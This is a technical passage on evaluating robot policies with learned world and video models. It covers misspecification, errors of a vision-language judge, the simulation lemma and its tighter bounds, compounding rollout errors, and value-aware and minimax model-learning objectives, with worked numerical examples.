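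When the states are adequate, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy is known. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, consider a finite environment from which a researcher can draw equally many samples for every state and action. To estimate the best policy's value to within ε in every state, the total number of samples has to grow, up to logarithmic factors, as

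$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Agarwal and colleagues also show that a fitted model can lead to a near-optimal policy before there are enough samples to estimate all the transition probabilities accurately, because many errors in individual probabilities hardly affect the value.

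*A variance analysis for POMDP policy evaluation* extends the bias and variance estimates to policies that act on observations instead of states. Such formulas become impractical for larger models. Researchers can instead refit the model to resampled logs and build confidence intervals from the results, as in *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016).

More data should also reduce this bias in a video evaluator, provided that the new recordings show the events in doubt. A table of counts has a separate estimate for each state, but a video network uses the same weights for every frame. If its training clips happen to contain too few slipped grasps, it may generate too few slips at every grasp in a rollout, as in the ten-step example. A thousand more hours of arms moving through empty space will do little to correct this. Quevedo and colleagues suspect that WorldGym handles objects poorly because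 far fewer of its training frames show contact with objects than show the gripper simply moving. Training on the larger of two versions of Bridge, a set of robot recordings, reduced their model's pixel error from 0.015 to 0.010. That was a replay test, which does not show whether the model generated slips at the right rate. Enlarging the network without adding data may even make its predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues found that large dynamics models predicted held-out transitions worse than small ones when the data set was small.

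### When no model in the class is right

More data cannot remove the bias from misspecification, which occurs when no model in the chosen class matches the environment. It only helps training find the best model in that class more reliably.

*Planning with Approximate and Learned Models of Markov Decision Processes* (Paduraru, 2007) illustrates this with a driver who can either cross a railway line or take a detour. The barrier is down 20 per cent of the time. Suppose it is down exactly when a train is coming. A model that draws each part of the next state independently can learn perfectly that the barrier is down 20 per cent of the time and that a train is coming 20 per cent of the time. It will still combine a raised barrier with an approaching train in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of its samples, although this never happens in reality. If the driver crosses whenever the barrier is up, about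 one rollout in six may end in a collision. Paduraru's alternative, cascade sampling, draws the parts in sequence, as the later model of Zhang and colleagues does.

The way a robot stores its joint angles can break the independence assumption. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the example of angles represented by their sine and cosine. The squares of the two numbers must add up to 1, but independent draws can make both numbers 1, which corresponds to no angle. A bigger network with the same assumption has the same fault. Zhang and colleagues compared models of many sizes and found that small ones that predicted the dimensions in sequence fitted held-out transitions better than large ones that predicted them independently.

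WorldGym does not have this fault, because its diffusion model generates all parts of a frame together. But a video model can be wrong in other ways that more training data will not fix. For example, a model might always show the most likely outcome. If a policy's grasp slips 30 per cent of the time, every generated grasp will hold, and the model's estimate of the success probability will be 1 instead of 0.7. A policy whose grasp slips only 5 per cent of the time will also score 1, so the laboratory can't use the scores to tell the two policies apart. If the slip rate rises to 55 per cent, the score will drop to 0.

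A diffusion model can in principle generate both outcomes in the right proportions, but developers may select against a model that does. Quevedo and colleagues compared versions of their model by the pixel error between generated and recorded videos because, they argued, the actions leave very little uncertainty about what happens. With the slipping grasp, a model that always shows a firm hold would fail to match 30 per cent of the recordings. A perfect model, which shows a slip at random in 30 per cent of its rollouts, would fail to match 42 per cent, because it would sometimes show a slip when the recording has a hold (0.3 × 0.7) and sometimes a hold when the recording has a slip (0.7 × 0.3). Pixel error would therefore favour the worse evaluator.

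Limited memory is another restriction. Suppose half of the cartons in a kitchen are full, full ones always slip, and empty ones never do. A task that requires lifting the same carton twice succeeds half of the time. If the first lift is no longer in a video model's context window when the second begins, the model samples the second outcome independently and gives a success rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This bias comes from failing to carry one fact through the rollout, rather than from using one estimate repeatedly as in the ten-step example. A larger training set doesn't help unless the model also gets a longer memory.

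A laboratory can look for misspecification by fitting the model to increasing amounts of data. Error from limited data keeps shrinking, while error from a wrong model class levels off. Measuring this error requires some policies with known values. Comparing models fitted to different parts of the log is not enough because, as Mannor and colleagues point out, errors from assumptions about a model's form are correlated across subsamples, so a model fitted to a second subsample will repeat them.

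Education researchers face this problem when they use a fitted model of students to compare teaching policies. Suppose a tutoring program can give pupils four exercises in the first week or one exercise a week for four weeks. Each exercise has a 30 per cent chance of teaching a skill to a pupil who lacks it, and a pupil who has the skill forgets it with probability 0.2 each week. At the end of the fourth week, 31 per cent of pupils on the first schedule have the skill, compared with 49 per cent on the second. A model without forgetting can't represent this difference, because it accounts only for the number of exercises. If it is fitted to the final test results of equal numbers of pupils on each schedule, it predicts 40 per cent for both. The log covers both policies, and adding results from more pupils in the same proportions would not correct the prediction.

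In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) had to choose among teaching policies built on different descriptions of the student. If they had scored each policy inside a model based on its own description, a mistake in that description would have affected both the policy and its score, so they used importance sampling instead. They then tried the best policies on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy did significantly better than a random policy and one designed by experts, and it improved an achievement-based reward by 32 per cent. A robotics laboratory usually cannot use importance sampling because its logs lack action probabilities.

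Larger video models should reduce misspecification when it comes from too little capacity, for example when a small network can't represent how cloth folds. Neither a larger model nor more data will supply a fact missing from the model's input, such as the weight of a closed carton.

### A judge that misses one success in five

Let $q$ be the true success rate in a set of videos. The judge's true-positive rate $t$ is the probability that it marks a successful attempt as a success, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the probability that it marks a failed attempt as a success. The judge passes a fraction $t$ of the successes, which make up a share $q$ of the videos, and a fraction $f$ of the failures, which make up the remaining $1-q$. The measured rate is therefore

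$$m=q\,t+(1-q)\,f=f+(t-f)\,q$$

Quevedo and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, on recordings from RT-1, a collection of real robot attempts with known outcomes. Its true-positive rate was 0.81 and its false-positive rate was 0.03. At those rates, a policy with a true success rate of 0.5 would have an estimated success rate of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.42.

With these rates, a perfect policy scores 81 per cent and one that always fails scores 3 per cent. Policies that succeed less than about 14 per cent of the time look better than they are, and all others look worse. A gap of 10 percentage points between two policies shrinks to 7.8, so it takes more rollouts to detect. The order stays correct if the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, but they may differ. Suppose policy A succeeds 50 per cent of the time but often hides the object behind the gripper, so the judge recognises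 only 81 per cent of its successes. Policy B succeeds 45 per cent of the time in plain view, and the judge recognises 95 per cent of its successes. With a false-positive rate of 0.03 for both, A scores 42 per cent and B scores 44 per cent.

A laboratory that knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$q=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

Correcting for the judge's error rates turns a measured success rate of 42 per cent back into 50. But those error rates are estimates. The true-positive rate of 0.81 has a standard error of 0.14, and if it were 0.67 or 0.95, the same policy would score 35 or 49 per cent before correction.

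Quevedo and colleagues measured these rates on real videos, and the judge may do worse on generated ones. In some of their generated videos, an orange disappears or one object turns into another, and it isn't obvious how a judge should mark such a rollout. Even if the judge's error rates on generated video were known, correcting for them would only give the robot's success rate inside the model. If the robot's true success rate is 50 per cent but it succeeds in 60 per cent of the model's rollouts, a judge with the RT-1 error rates would report 49.8 per cent. This estimate would be close to the true rate only because the two errors cancel, and a better judge would make it worse.

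WorldGym's results on LIBERO let us roughly separate the two errors. The policy was OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy that had also collected some of the world model's training data, so it stayed close to situations the model had seen in training. On simulator videos from the Object suite, GPT-4o had a true-positive rate of 0.95 and no false positives. The third column of the table applies those rates to the simulator's success rates for all four suites.

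| LIBERO suite | Success rate in the simulator | Expected score with judge errors alone | WorldGym's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Object | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Goal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Long | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The judge's errors on simulator videos explain at most 0.05 of any gap, while the gaps range from 0.16 to 0.31. Each estimate rests on only 32 rollouts, and the table's source reports standard errors from 0.06 to 0.22, so any single row is weak evidence. But all four estimates are well below what these judge errors would produce. The rest of the shortfall must come mainly from the generated video itself or from the judge recognising fewer successes in generated video than in simulator video.

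A larger video model trained on more data could help with both, since a judge can grade a clear video more easily than one in which objects blur or vanish. It would not help with the mistakes that the judge makes on real recordings, which require a better judge. A newer vision-language model may well be one, but evaluators also need to measure its error rates against human labels, preferably on generated videos and separately for each policy.

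## How one-step errors grow over a rollout

On LIBERO's longest suite, WorldGym estimated a success rate of 0.16, whereas the judge's errors alone would have given about 0.45. A very small error at each step could account for the gap. Suppose the generated video has a 0.002 probability of ruining a successful attempt at every step, for instance by making a held object vanish. After 520 steps, only 35 per cent of the successful attempts would remain, and the expected score would fall from 0.45 to 0.16. The rate of 0.002 is a guess chosen to fit the result, but the example shows how accurate a model must be at each step for a long rollout to be reliable.

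The standard result on how one-step errors add up is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002 in work on exploration. It uses a bound on a model's one-step error to bound the error of the value estimate.

### The simulation lemma

One-step error here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a mug slips with probability 0.30 in reality and 0.25 in the model, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.05.

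The proof uses hybrid rollouts, in which the real environment produces the first $k$ steps and the model produces the rest. Let $W_k$ be the policy's value in such a hybrid. Then $W_0$ is the model's estimate and $W_H$ is the true value. Replacing one model step at a time with a real step leads from one to the other:

$$V^\pi-\hat V^\pi=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\big(W_{k+1}-W_k\big)$$

The hybrids behind $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ have the same real steps at the start and the same model steps at the end. They differ only in the single step between these parts, so each term of the sum is a one-step error, weighted by its effect on the rest of the rollout:

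$$W_{k+1}-W_k=\mathbb E_{s_k,a_k}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s_k,a_k)-\hat T(s'\mid s_k,a_k)\big)\,\hat V_{k+1}(s')\Big]$$

$T$ is the real probability of the next state and $\hat T$ is the model's. $\hat V_{k+1}(s')$ is the reward still to come if the model takes over at $s'$. The states and actions $s_k,a_k$ come from running the target policy in the real environment. The formula assumes the reward function is known. An error of up to $\varepsilon_R$ in each reward would add at most $H\varepsilon_R$.

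The packing example can be used to check this. The real belt jams after 40 per cent of fast steps and the model's belt after 25 per cent, so the model overstates the chance of a clear belt by 0.15. At the first step, the belt is certainly clear. In the model, a clear belt with two steps left is worth 3.5 parts and a jammed one is worth 1, so the error adds 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 parts to the estimate. At the second step, the real belt is clear with probability 0.6, and a clear belt is now worth 2 parts more than a jammed one, so the error adds another 0.6 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.18. The sum, 0.555, equals the gap between the estimate of 4.875 and the true value of 4.32.

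To get a bound from the sum, suppose that the total variation error is at most ε at every step and that the reward still to come lies between 0 and some maximum $B_{k+1}$. A shift of probability ε can change an average of such values by at most $\varepsilon B_{k+1}$, so

$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}B_{k+1}$$

### Linear or quadratic growth

Textbooks and papers disagree about how fast this bound grows. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the growth linear in the horizon. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call it quadratic. Both describe discounted problems without a fixed end, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the effective horizon, for example 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Leaving out constants, they write the bound as

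$$\frac{\varepsilon\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Since $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, these are the same bound. Jiang keeps the maximum value as a separate factor, while Luo and colleagues count its growth with the horizon as part of the error.

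The same thing happens with a fixed horizon. If a policy can earn up to 1 at every step, $B_{k+1}$ is the number of steps left, and the bound is $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound. It also doubles the maximum value, so the bound as a share of that maximum roughly doubles.

In a task with one reward for success at the end, the value never exceeds 1, however long the task lasts. Every $B_{k+1}$ is 1, so the bound is $H\varepsilon$, which is linear in $H$ under either convention. Luo and colleagues say that some methods for training policies use rollouts of fewer than ten steps because of the quadratic growth. An evaluator of robot policies can't shorten its rollouts this way without a learned value function to estimate the return from the remaining steps, because the only reward comes at the end.

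### A bound that cannot exceed the possible

With a one-step error of 0.005, the lemma's bound on the error in the success probability reaches 1.1 at 220 steps, although that error cannot exceed 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains that the usual proof counts another 0.5 per cent of the total probability as misplaced at every step, even after the model has misplaced all of it.

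They instead keep track of the overlap, meaning the probability that the real and modelled distributions of states have in common. Both rollouts begin in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. At each step, at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of it survives. After $H$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and a success estimate can be wrong only by what lies outside it:

$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

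For discounted rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, Lobel and Parr's bound is

$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

(They use a distance twice as large as total variation, so their formula has half that distance in place of ε.) With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and exact rewards, the older bound allows an error of 495 on a scale with a maximum of 100, while the new one allows 83.

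The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.005 at the shortest and longest horizons in LIBERO. For rewards at every step, it shows the error as a share of the maximum value.

| Bound on the error | 220 steps | 520 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the end, simulation lemma | 1.10 | 2.60 |
| Success at the end, tight bound | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Reward at every step, simulation lemma | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| Reward at every step, tight bound | 0.39 | 0.64 |

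Model errors distort the estimate of a policy's value relatively more when only success at the end counts. If the policy also earns rewards along the way, the estimate includes some from before the model's predictions become inaccurate.

Lobel and Parr also prove that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, by constructing a case that reaches it. A robot version of this case is a policy that never drops a mug, evaluated in a model where it drops the mug with probability 0.005 at every step and any drop means failure. The true success rate is 1, but the model's estimate after 220 steps is 0.33.

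Most models will do better than this, because their errors partly cancel. A model may turn some failures into successes and vice versa, and a policy may pick the mug up again. But to guarantee a success estimate within 0.05 of the truth, a laboratory has to plan for the worst case and keep the one-step error below about 0.00023 at 220 steps and 0.0001 at 520. An error of 0.0001 means one wrong outcome in 10,000 steps, which is hard even to measure.

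### Generating several frames at once

Many video models generate frames in chunks. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, work with one called Ctrl-World, which generates five frames at a time for each of three cameras. If each frame corresponds to one action, a task of 220 steps takes 44 chunks. The lemma still applies, with a chunk in place of a step and the error of a whole chunk, $\varepsilon_c$, in place of ε:

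$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon_c)^{H/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames in a chunk. If a five-frame chunk had an error of 0.005, the same as the earlier single-step error, the bound would drop from 0.67 to 0.20 at 220 steps and from 0.93 to 0.41 at 520. But more can go wrong in five frames than in one. If the chunk's error is five times as large, 0.025, the bound at 220 steps is again 0.67.

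Generating in chunks improves the guarantee only when the model predicts several frames more accurately together than one after another. That is plausible for short chunks, but long ones require the model to predict further ahead from the same information. In WorldGym's replay tests, medium-length chunks did best, which fits this trade-off.

### Training losses that do not control the error

The poor reputation of model rollouts is odd if their error grows only linearly. Jiang points out that linear growth is generally the best that methods learning from single transitions can achieve, and that many model-free methods do no better. When the goal is to find a good policy instead of evaluating a given one, error often grows quadratically in popular model-free methods but linearly in model-based ones.

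Jiang's possible explanation is that the trouble lies in the one-step error itself. In theory, a researcher fits a probabilistic model by maximum likelihood, which makes the logged next states as probable as possible. If the true dynamics are in the model class and there are enough data, this makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence small. This is another measure of how far the model's distribution is from the real one, and it limits the total variation distance through Pinsker's inequality:

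$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Guaranteeing a total variation error of 0.005 this way requires a divergence below 0.00005. The data must also cover the states that the target policy visits, because the lemma averages errors over those states but training averages them over the logged data.

Jiang writes that, in practice, deep reinforcement learning mostly uses models that output a single next state, and trains them to reduce the squared distance between that output and the logged state. A model can minimize this loss and still have the largest possible total variation error. For the cube that either stays in the gripper or falls to the table, the prediction with the lowest squared error is again a cube hovering halfway down. Real cubes never end up there, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

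The distance can be 1 even when nothing is random. If a cube always lands at one spot and the model always puts it a millimetre to the left, the two distributions have no outcome in common. Whether this matters depends on the values in the second formula above. Jiang shows that a prediction close to the true state is enough if the policy's value inside the model changes smoothly from state to state. If moving the state by a distance $d$ changes the value by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$, then a prediction error of size $d$ adds at most $Ld$ to the error in value at that step. Pushing a box across a table may satisfy this condition. Grasping often doesn't, because a millimetre can decide whether the fingers close around the rim of a cup or miss it.

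Jiang argues from theory and does not test how much of the reputation this explains. Earlier experiments by Erik Talvitie give the argument some support. Models of raw pixels in those experiments produced images that the real system could never show, and such images would have been rare if the models' total variation error had been small.

Video diffusion models avoid part of the problem because they sample an outcome instead of averaging over outcomes. However, total variation is too strict a standard for them. A model that renders every frame slightly too dark may have a total variation error of 1 and still produce correct success rates if the policy and the judge ignore the difference. A guarantee for video evaluators would have to be based only on errors that change the policy's actions or the judge's verdict.

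### When a model's outputs become its inputs

In ordinary training, the model is given a real state and predicts the next one. In a rollout, only the first state is real, and the model predicts each later state from its own previous prediction. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes two errors that make each other worse. The model is imperfect, and from the second step on its input is also wrong. That input may be a state that cannot occur in the real environment, so the training data contain nothing like it.

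How a model handles inputs that already contain errors can matter more than its accuracy on real inputs. For example, three models might each misplace a mug by 1 millimetre when the input is real. At each later step of a rollout, each model adds another 1-millimetre error in the same direction, but the first enlarges the existing error by 10 per cent, the second leaves it unchanged and the third shrinks it by 10 per cent. After 20 steps, the mug is off by 57, 20 and 9 millimetres, although all three models would score the same on a test of one-step accuracy on recorded data.

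The simulation lemma counts one-step errors only in states that the real environment reaches. If a model's total variation error is small, its rollouts mostly stay among those states, so its predictions from impossible states have little effect on the estimate. But if the model predicts a hovering cube, its first output is already an impossible state. The lemma then gives no useful bound, and the estimate depends on what the model predicts from a state that was absent from its training data.

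One remedy is to put such situations into the training data. Talvitie's Hallucinated Replay and a similar method that Venkatraman and colleagues proposed in 2015 do this by using the model's own predictions as inputs. The model predicts a state along a recorded trajectory, and training pairs this prediction with the real state that came next, so the model learns to return from its errors to the recorded path. Talvitie (2016) reports in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the method substantially improves planning with flawed models. He also derives an error bound that ties an agent's performance more closely to the model's ability to self-correct than to its one-step accuracy.

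Talvitie's guarantees are for deterministic environments. Randomness is a problem because the prediction and the recording can differ without either being wrong. If the model predicts that a grasp holds but the recorded grasp slipped, the training pair shows a mug held firmly and then, a moment later, on the table.

Asadi and colleagues remove the impossible inputs instead. Their multi-step model consists of $H$ separate functions. The function for step $h$ takes the real starting state and the first $h$ actions and predicts the state after them. Predicted states are still necessary for choosing the policy's next action, but the model never receives them as inputs. For deterministic environments with a smooth reward, Asadi and colleagues compare the two designs through these bounds on the value error:

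$$\text{one-step: }L\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(H-h)\,e_1^{(h)}\qquad\text{multi-step: }L\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}e_h$$

$L$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state. $e_1^{(h)}$ is the average error of a one-step prediction made from the $h$-th state, and $e_h$ is the average error of predicting $h$ steps ahead from the start. If the horizon is eight and all these errors are equal, the one-step bound is 28 times the error and the multi-step bound is 7 times the error.

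The errors are unlikely to be equal, though. Luo and colleagues note that dynamics over many steps can be much more complex than over one, so direct predictions may be less accurate. But in three simulated control tasks, Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, the multi-step model made smaller errors than the one-step model at longer horizons. When Asadi and colleagues used the models to help train policies, looking up to eight steps ahead, the multi-step model did as well as the one-step model or better in all three tasks over 100 runs. They had to train a function for every step, but this less than doubled the total running time. They left large image-based tasks for future work. Training 220 separate functions would be impractical for a video model.

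*Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the separate functions with one model that accepts action sequences of varying length. The model predicts from a state several steps back and the actions since then, so fewer predictions become inputs for later ones. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed this design for rollouts of whole episodes. ADM-v2 can therefore evaluate a policy by adding up predicted rewards to the end of the episode, without a learned value function for the remaining steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls ADM-v2 the first successful full-horizon method. It reports that episodes last up to 1,000 steps in the locomotion tasks of D4RL, a collection of logged data for offline reinforcement learning.

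This is much longer than the older advice to stop before ten steps, but the locomotion tasks are favourable because a short list of joint positions and speeds describes the state and the reward arrives throughout the episode. ADM-v2 also performed well at policy learning when combined with a penalty for uncertain predictions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses no such penalty. Its policies were more sensitive to compounding errors, so it adapts the length of each rollout instead of always running to the end.

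### Persistent Robot World Models

Bardhan and colleagues found the same mismatch between training and use in Ctrl-World. It learned from clips in DROID by generating five frames after six real ones. In a rollout its own frames gradually replace the real ones, and within seconds a bowl could dissolve into a shapeless blob. More training of the same kind would not help, they argue, because it never includes a flawed history. They therefore trained Ctrl-World further on its own rollouts, in four stages:

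1. Start from one real observation and generate between zero and nine chunks from recorded actions. The number is random, so the history ranges from clean to badly degraded.
2. Generate 16 alternative continuations from that same history.
3. Compare each continuation with the recorded frames for that moment, using three measures of image similarity on all three cameras.
4. Adjust the model towards the five most similar continuations and away from the five least similar.

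The last stage minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\,r\,\|\hat x^{+}-x\|^2+(1-r)\,\|\hat x^{-}-x\|^2\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a generated continuation and $r$ is its score relative to the others, from 0 to 1. After adding noise to $x$, the method asks both the current model and a slowly updated copy to restore it. The prediction $\hat x^{+}$ lies in the direction in which the current model has moved away from the copy, and $\hat x^{-}$ lies in the opposite direction. A high score therefore reinforces the change and a low score reverses it.

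Bardhan and colleagues first tested the resulting model, PersistWorld, by replaying recorded actions for 14 chunks, or about 11 seconds. The LPIPS error, which measures visible difference between images, fell from 0.081 to 0.070 for the external cameras and from 0.310 to 0.277 for the wrist camera. PersistWorld's video was closer to the recording than Ctrl-World's in about 98 per cent of paired comparisons. Eight experts who compared videos without knowing their source preferred PersistWorld's in 174 of 217 votes. Both models' predictions still got worse as the rollout went on, but PersistWorld's did so more slowly.

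They also tried a simpler method, similar to Hallucinated Replay, that gives the model its own generated history and trains it to predict the recorded frames directly. Over ten chunks, this reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.35 decibels on the external cameras, against 25.52 for the full method. The full method had improved on the original Ctrl-World by 1.40 decibels over 14 chunks. The two tests differ in length, but much of the benefit probably comes from training on generated histories in any form. The full method learned faster, and after 240 training steps it had passed the simpler method's score at 2,400. Always using three chunks of generated history gave 25.53 decibels, so the length of the history made little difference.

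All of these tests replay recorded actions, so they show that the video stays stable, but not that it leads to correct success rates. To test the success rates, Bardhan and colleagues ran three vision-language-action policies on three tasks: putting a banana in a box, putting a block in a bowl and rotating a marker. For each pair of policy and task, they ran five real trials, 45 in total, and 11 rollouts in each video model. They scored the robot by the share of a task's stages it completed.

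PersistWorld's scores had a correlation of 0.822 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.006, compared with 0.796 and 0.053 for Ctrl-World. There were too few trials to tell whether these differences reflect a real improvement in evaluation. If the correlations are over the nine combinations, a standard 95 per cent interval for 0.822 runs from about 0.35 to 0.96. The ranking errors behind the MMRV are just as uncertain, because a single trial can change a five-trial average by up to 0.2.

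Both video models made the tasks look easier than they were, whereas WorldGym's estimates on LIBERO were too low. Stable video can still be too optimistic, since a missed grasp that turns into a successful one can look sharp and consistent in every frame. Training that scores continuations by their similarity to a recording might encourage this optimism, because such scores favour the more common outcome, as pixel error does. Where most grasps hold, the training may make slips rarer than they should be. But Ctrl-World was already too optimistic without this training, so the scoring can't be the whole cause.

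## Training a model for evaluation rather than for prediction

Bardhan and colleagues trained PersistWorld to generate continuations that resembled the recording. Most training losses have a similar aim and weight each detail of the data by its size, but a policy's value often depends on a few small details.

Suppose a camera looks down at a table where a robot has to lift a mug. The background fills 95 per cent of the pixels, the arm 4 per cent and the mug 1 per cent. A grasp holds if the gripper closes within a centimetre of the mug's centre and slips otherwise. The policy under evaluation misses the centre by more than a centimetre in 30 per cent of its attempts, so its success probability is 0.7.

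A crisp video model renders the background with a typical brightness error of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, but shows every grasp holding. A grainy model has a background error of 0.05 and gets every grasp right. If a mug in the wrong place adds a squared error of 0.25 over 1 per cent of the image, and both models draw the arm perfectly, their mean squared pixel errors after the grasp are

$$\text{crisp: }0.95\times0.02^2+0.3\times0.01\times0.25\approx0.0011\qquad\text{grainy: }0.95\times0.05^2\approx0.0024$$

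The crisp model has less than half the pixel error, yet it estimates a success probability of 1. Fixing every grasp would lower its loss by only 0.00075, so training does little to correct the estimate. By comparison, halving the grainy model's background error would lower that model's loss by 0.0018. Training could get both the grasps and the background right with unlimited data and a large enough network, but they conflict when capacity and training time are limited.

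*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the extreme example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but gives the correct value for every policy that ignores the television. But a robot policy that takes the whole image as input might behave differently in front of a blank screen.

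Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch in 2020. They found that the likelihood of a learned dynamics model was often uncorrelated with the reward a controller earned by planning with it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on video world models has encountered the same mismatch without using the remedies already available in reinforcement learning.

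Control performance is only indirect evidence of how well a model evaluates policies, though. A controller needs the model to rank actions correctly, so it performs just as well if the model overstates the value of every action by the same amount. An evaluator using that model would give every policy the wrong value. Likelihood can also be a useful guide, since the sequential models of Zhang and colleagues improved both likelihood and value estimates.

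### Weighting errors by their effect on value

The formula behind the simulation lemma multiplies each error in a next state's probability by the value of that state. Moving probability between two states of equal value therefore does no harm. Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns this into a training loss:

$$\min_{\hat T}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{V\in\mathcal F}\Big(\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big)^2\Big]$$

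$\mathcal D$ is the log and $\mathcal F$ is a set of candidate value functions. The recorded next states stand in for the unknown $T$. In the mug example, let $\mathcal F$ contain one function, equal to 1 if the gripper holds the mug after the grasp and 0 otherwise. This function does not depend on the background, so errors there no longer add to the loss. The crisp model is wrong by 1 on 30 per cent of grasps, so its loss is 0.3, while the grainy model's loss is 0.

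The laboratory has to choose $\mathcal F$ before training. Ideally, $\mathcal F$ would contain only the target policy's value function, but the evaluation is supposed to find that function. The lemma partly solves this problem because it uses the policy's value function inside the model, and the laboratory can compute that one. This function changes whenever the model changes, so training has to alternate between updating the model and updating the function.

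Christopher Grimm and colleagues asked in 2020 when two models are interchangeable for a given purpose. Their answer, value equivalence, uses the Bellman update, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal B_\pi v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if its Bellman updates match the real ones for every π in Π and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$. When γ is below 1, a policy's true value function is the only function that the real update leaves unchanged. If the model's update matches the real one on that function, it also leaves the function unchanged, so the model gives the policy its correct value. Adding policies or functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models, and when the sets contain all policies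 and all functions, only the true dynamics remain.

A robot version of a construction by Jiang shows how a model can evaluate one policy correctly and another incorrectly. A mug's handle points left or right with equal probability, and a grasp succeeds only from the handle's side. A policy that picks a side at random succeeds half the time. A faulty model shows a mug without a handle and predicts a reward of 0.5 for a grasp from either side, which gives the random policy its correct value. A policy that looks for the handle and grasps from that side always succeeds in reality, but the model still gives it a value of 0.5.

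On a log from the random policy, the faulty model can even have a lower loss than the correct one. The loss associated with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is computed by replaying the recorded actions in the model and comparing only the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. The correct model draws the handle's direction again at random, so its prediction of 0 or 1 is wrong half the time and its mean squared error is 1/2. The faulty model is always off by 0.5, so its error is 1/4. More data does not remove the faulty model's advantage. Jiang also shows that, even in an environment without randomness, the loss may not reveal that a model is wrong unless the log covers whole sequences of actions, as importance sampling requires.

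### Searching for the worst case

Cameron Voloshin, Nan Jiang and Yisong Yue designed minimax model learning (2021) with off-policy evaluation in mind. It chooses the model whose worst error is smallest:

$$\min_{\hat T}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W,\,V\in\mathcal F}\ \Big|\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(x)]-V(s')\Big)\Big]\Big|$$

The inner parentheses give how much the model overestimates the value of the next state, and $w$ reweights the log towards the situations that the target policy visits. Because the absolute value is outside the average, an overestimate in one state can cancel an underestimate in another, as it would in the final value estimate. Value-aware learning squares the error in each state separately, so it penalises both.

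A small loss guarantees a small evaluation error if $\mathcal W$ contains the right weights and $\mathcal F$ contains the target policy's value function under every candidate model. The laboratory doesn't have to know these functions, but its sets must be large enough to include them. But larger sets make the worst case harder to find, and with a limited log, the search may pick out an error due to chance.

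Dann and colleagues search over policies instead:

$$\min_{\hat T}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \big|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi\big|$$

Here the laboratory has to specify the set Π of policies it cares about. If Π contains only policies that lift mugs by the rim, the trained model can draw the handle anywhere, and it may then misjudge a later policy that uses the handle.

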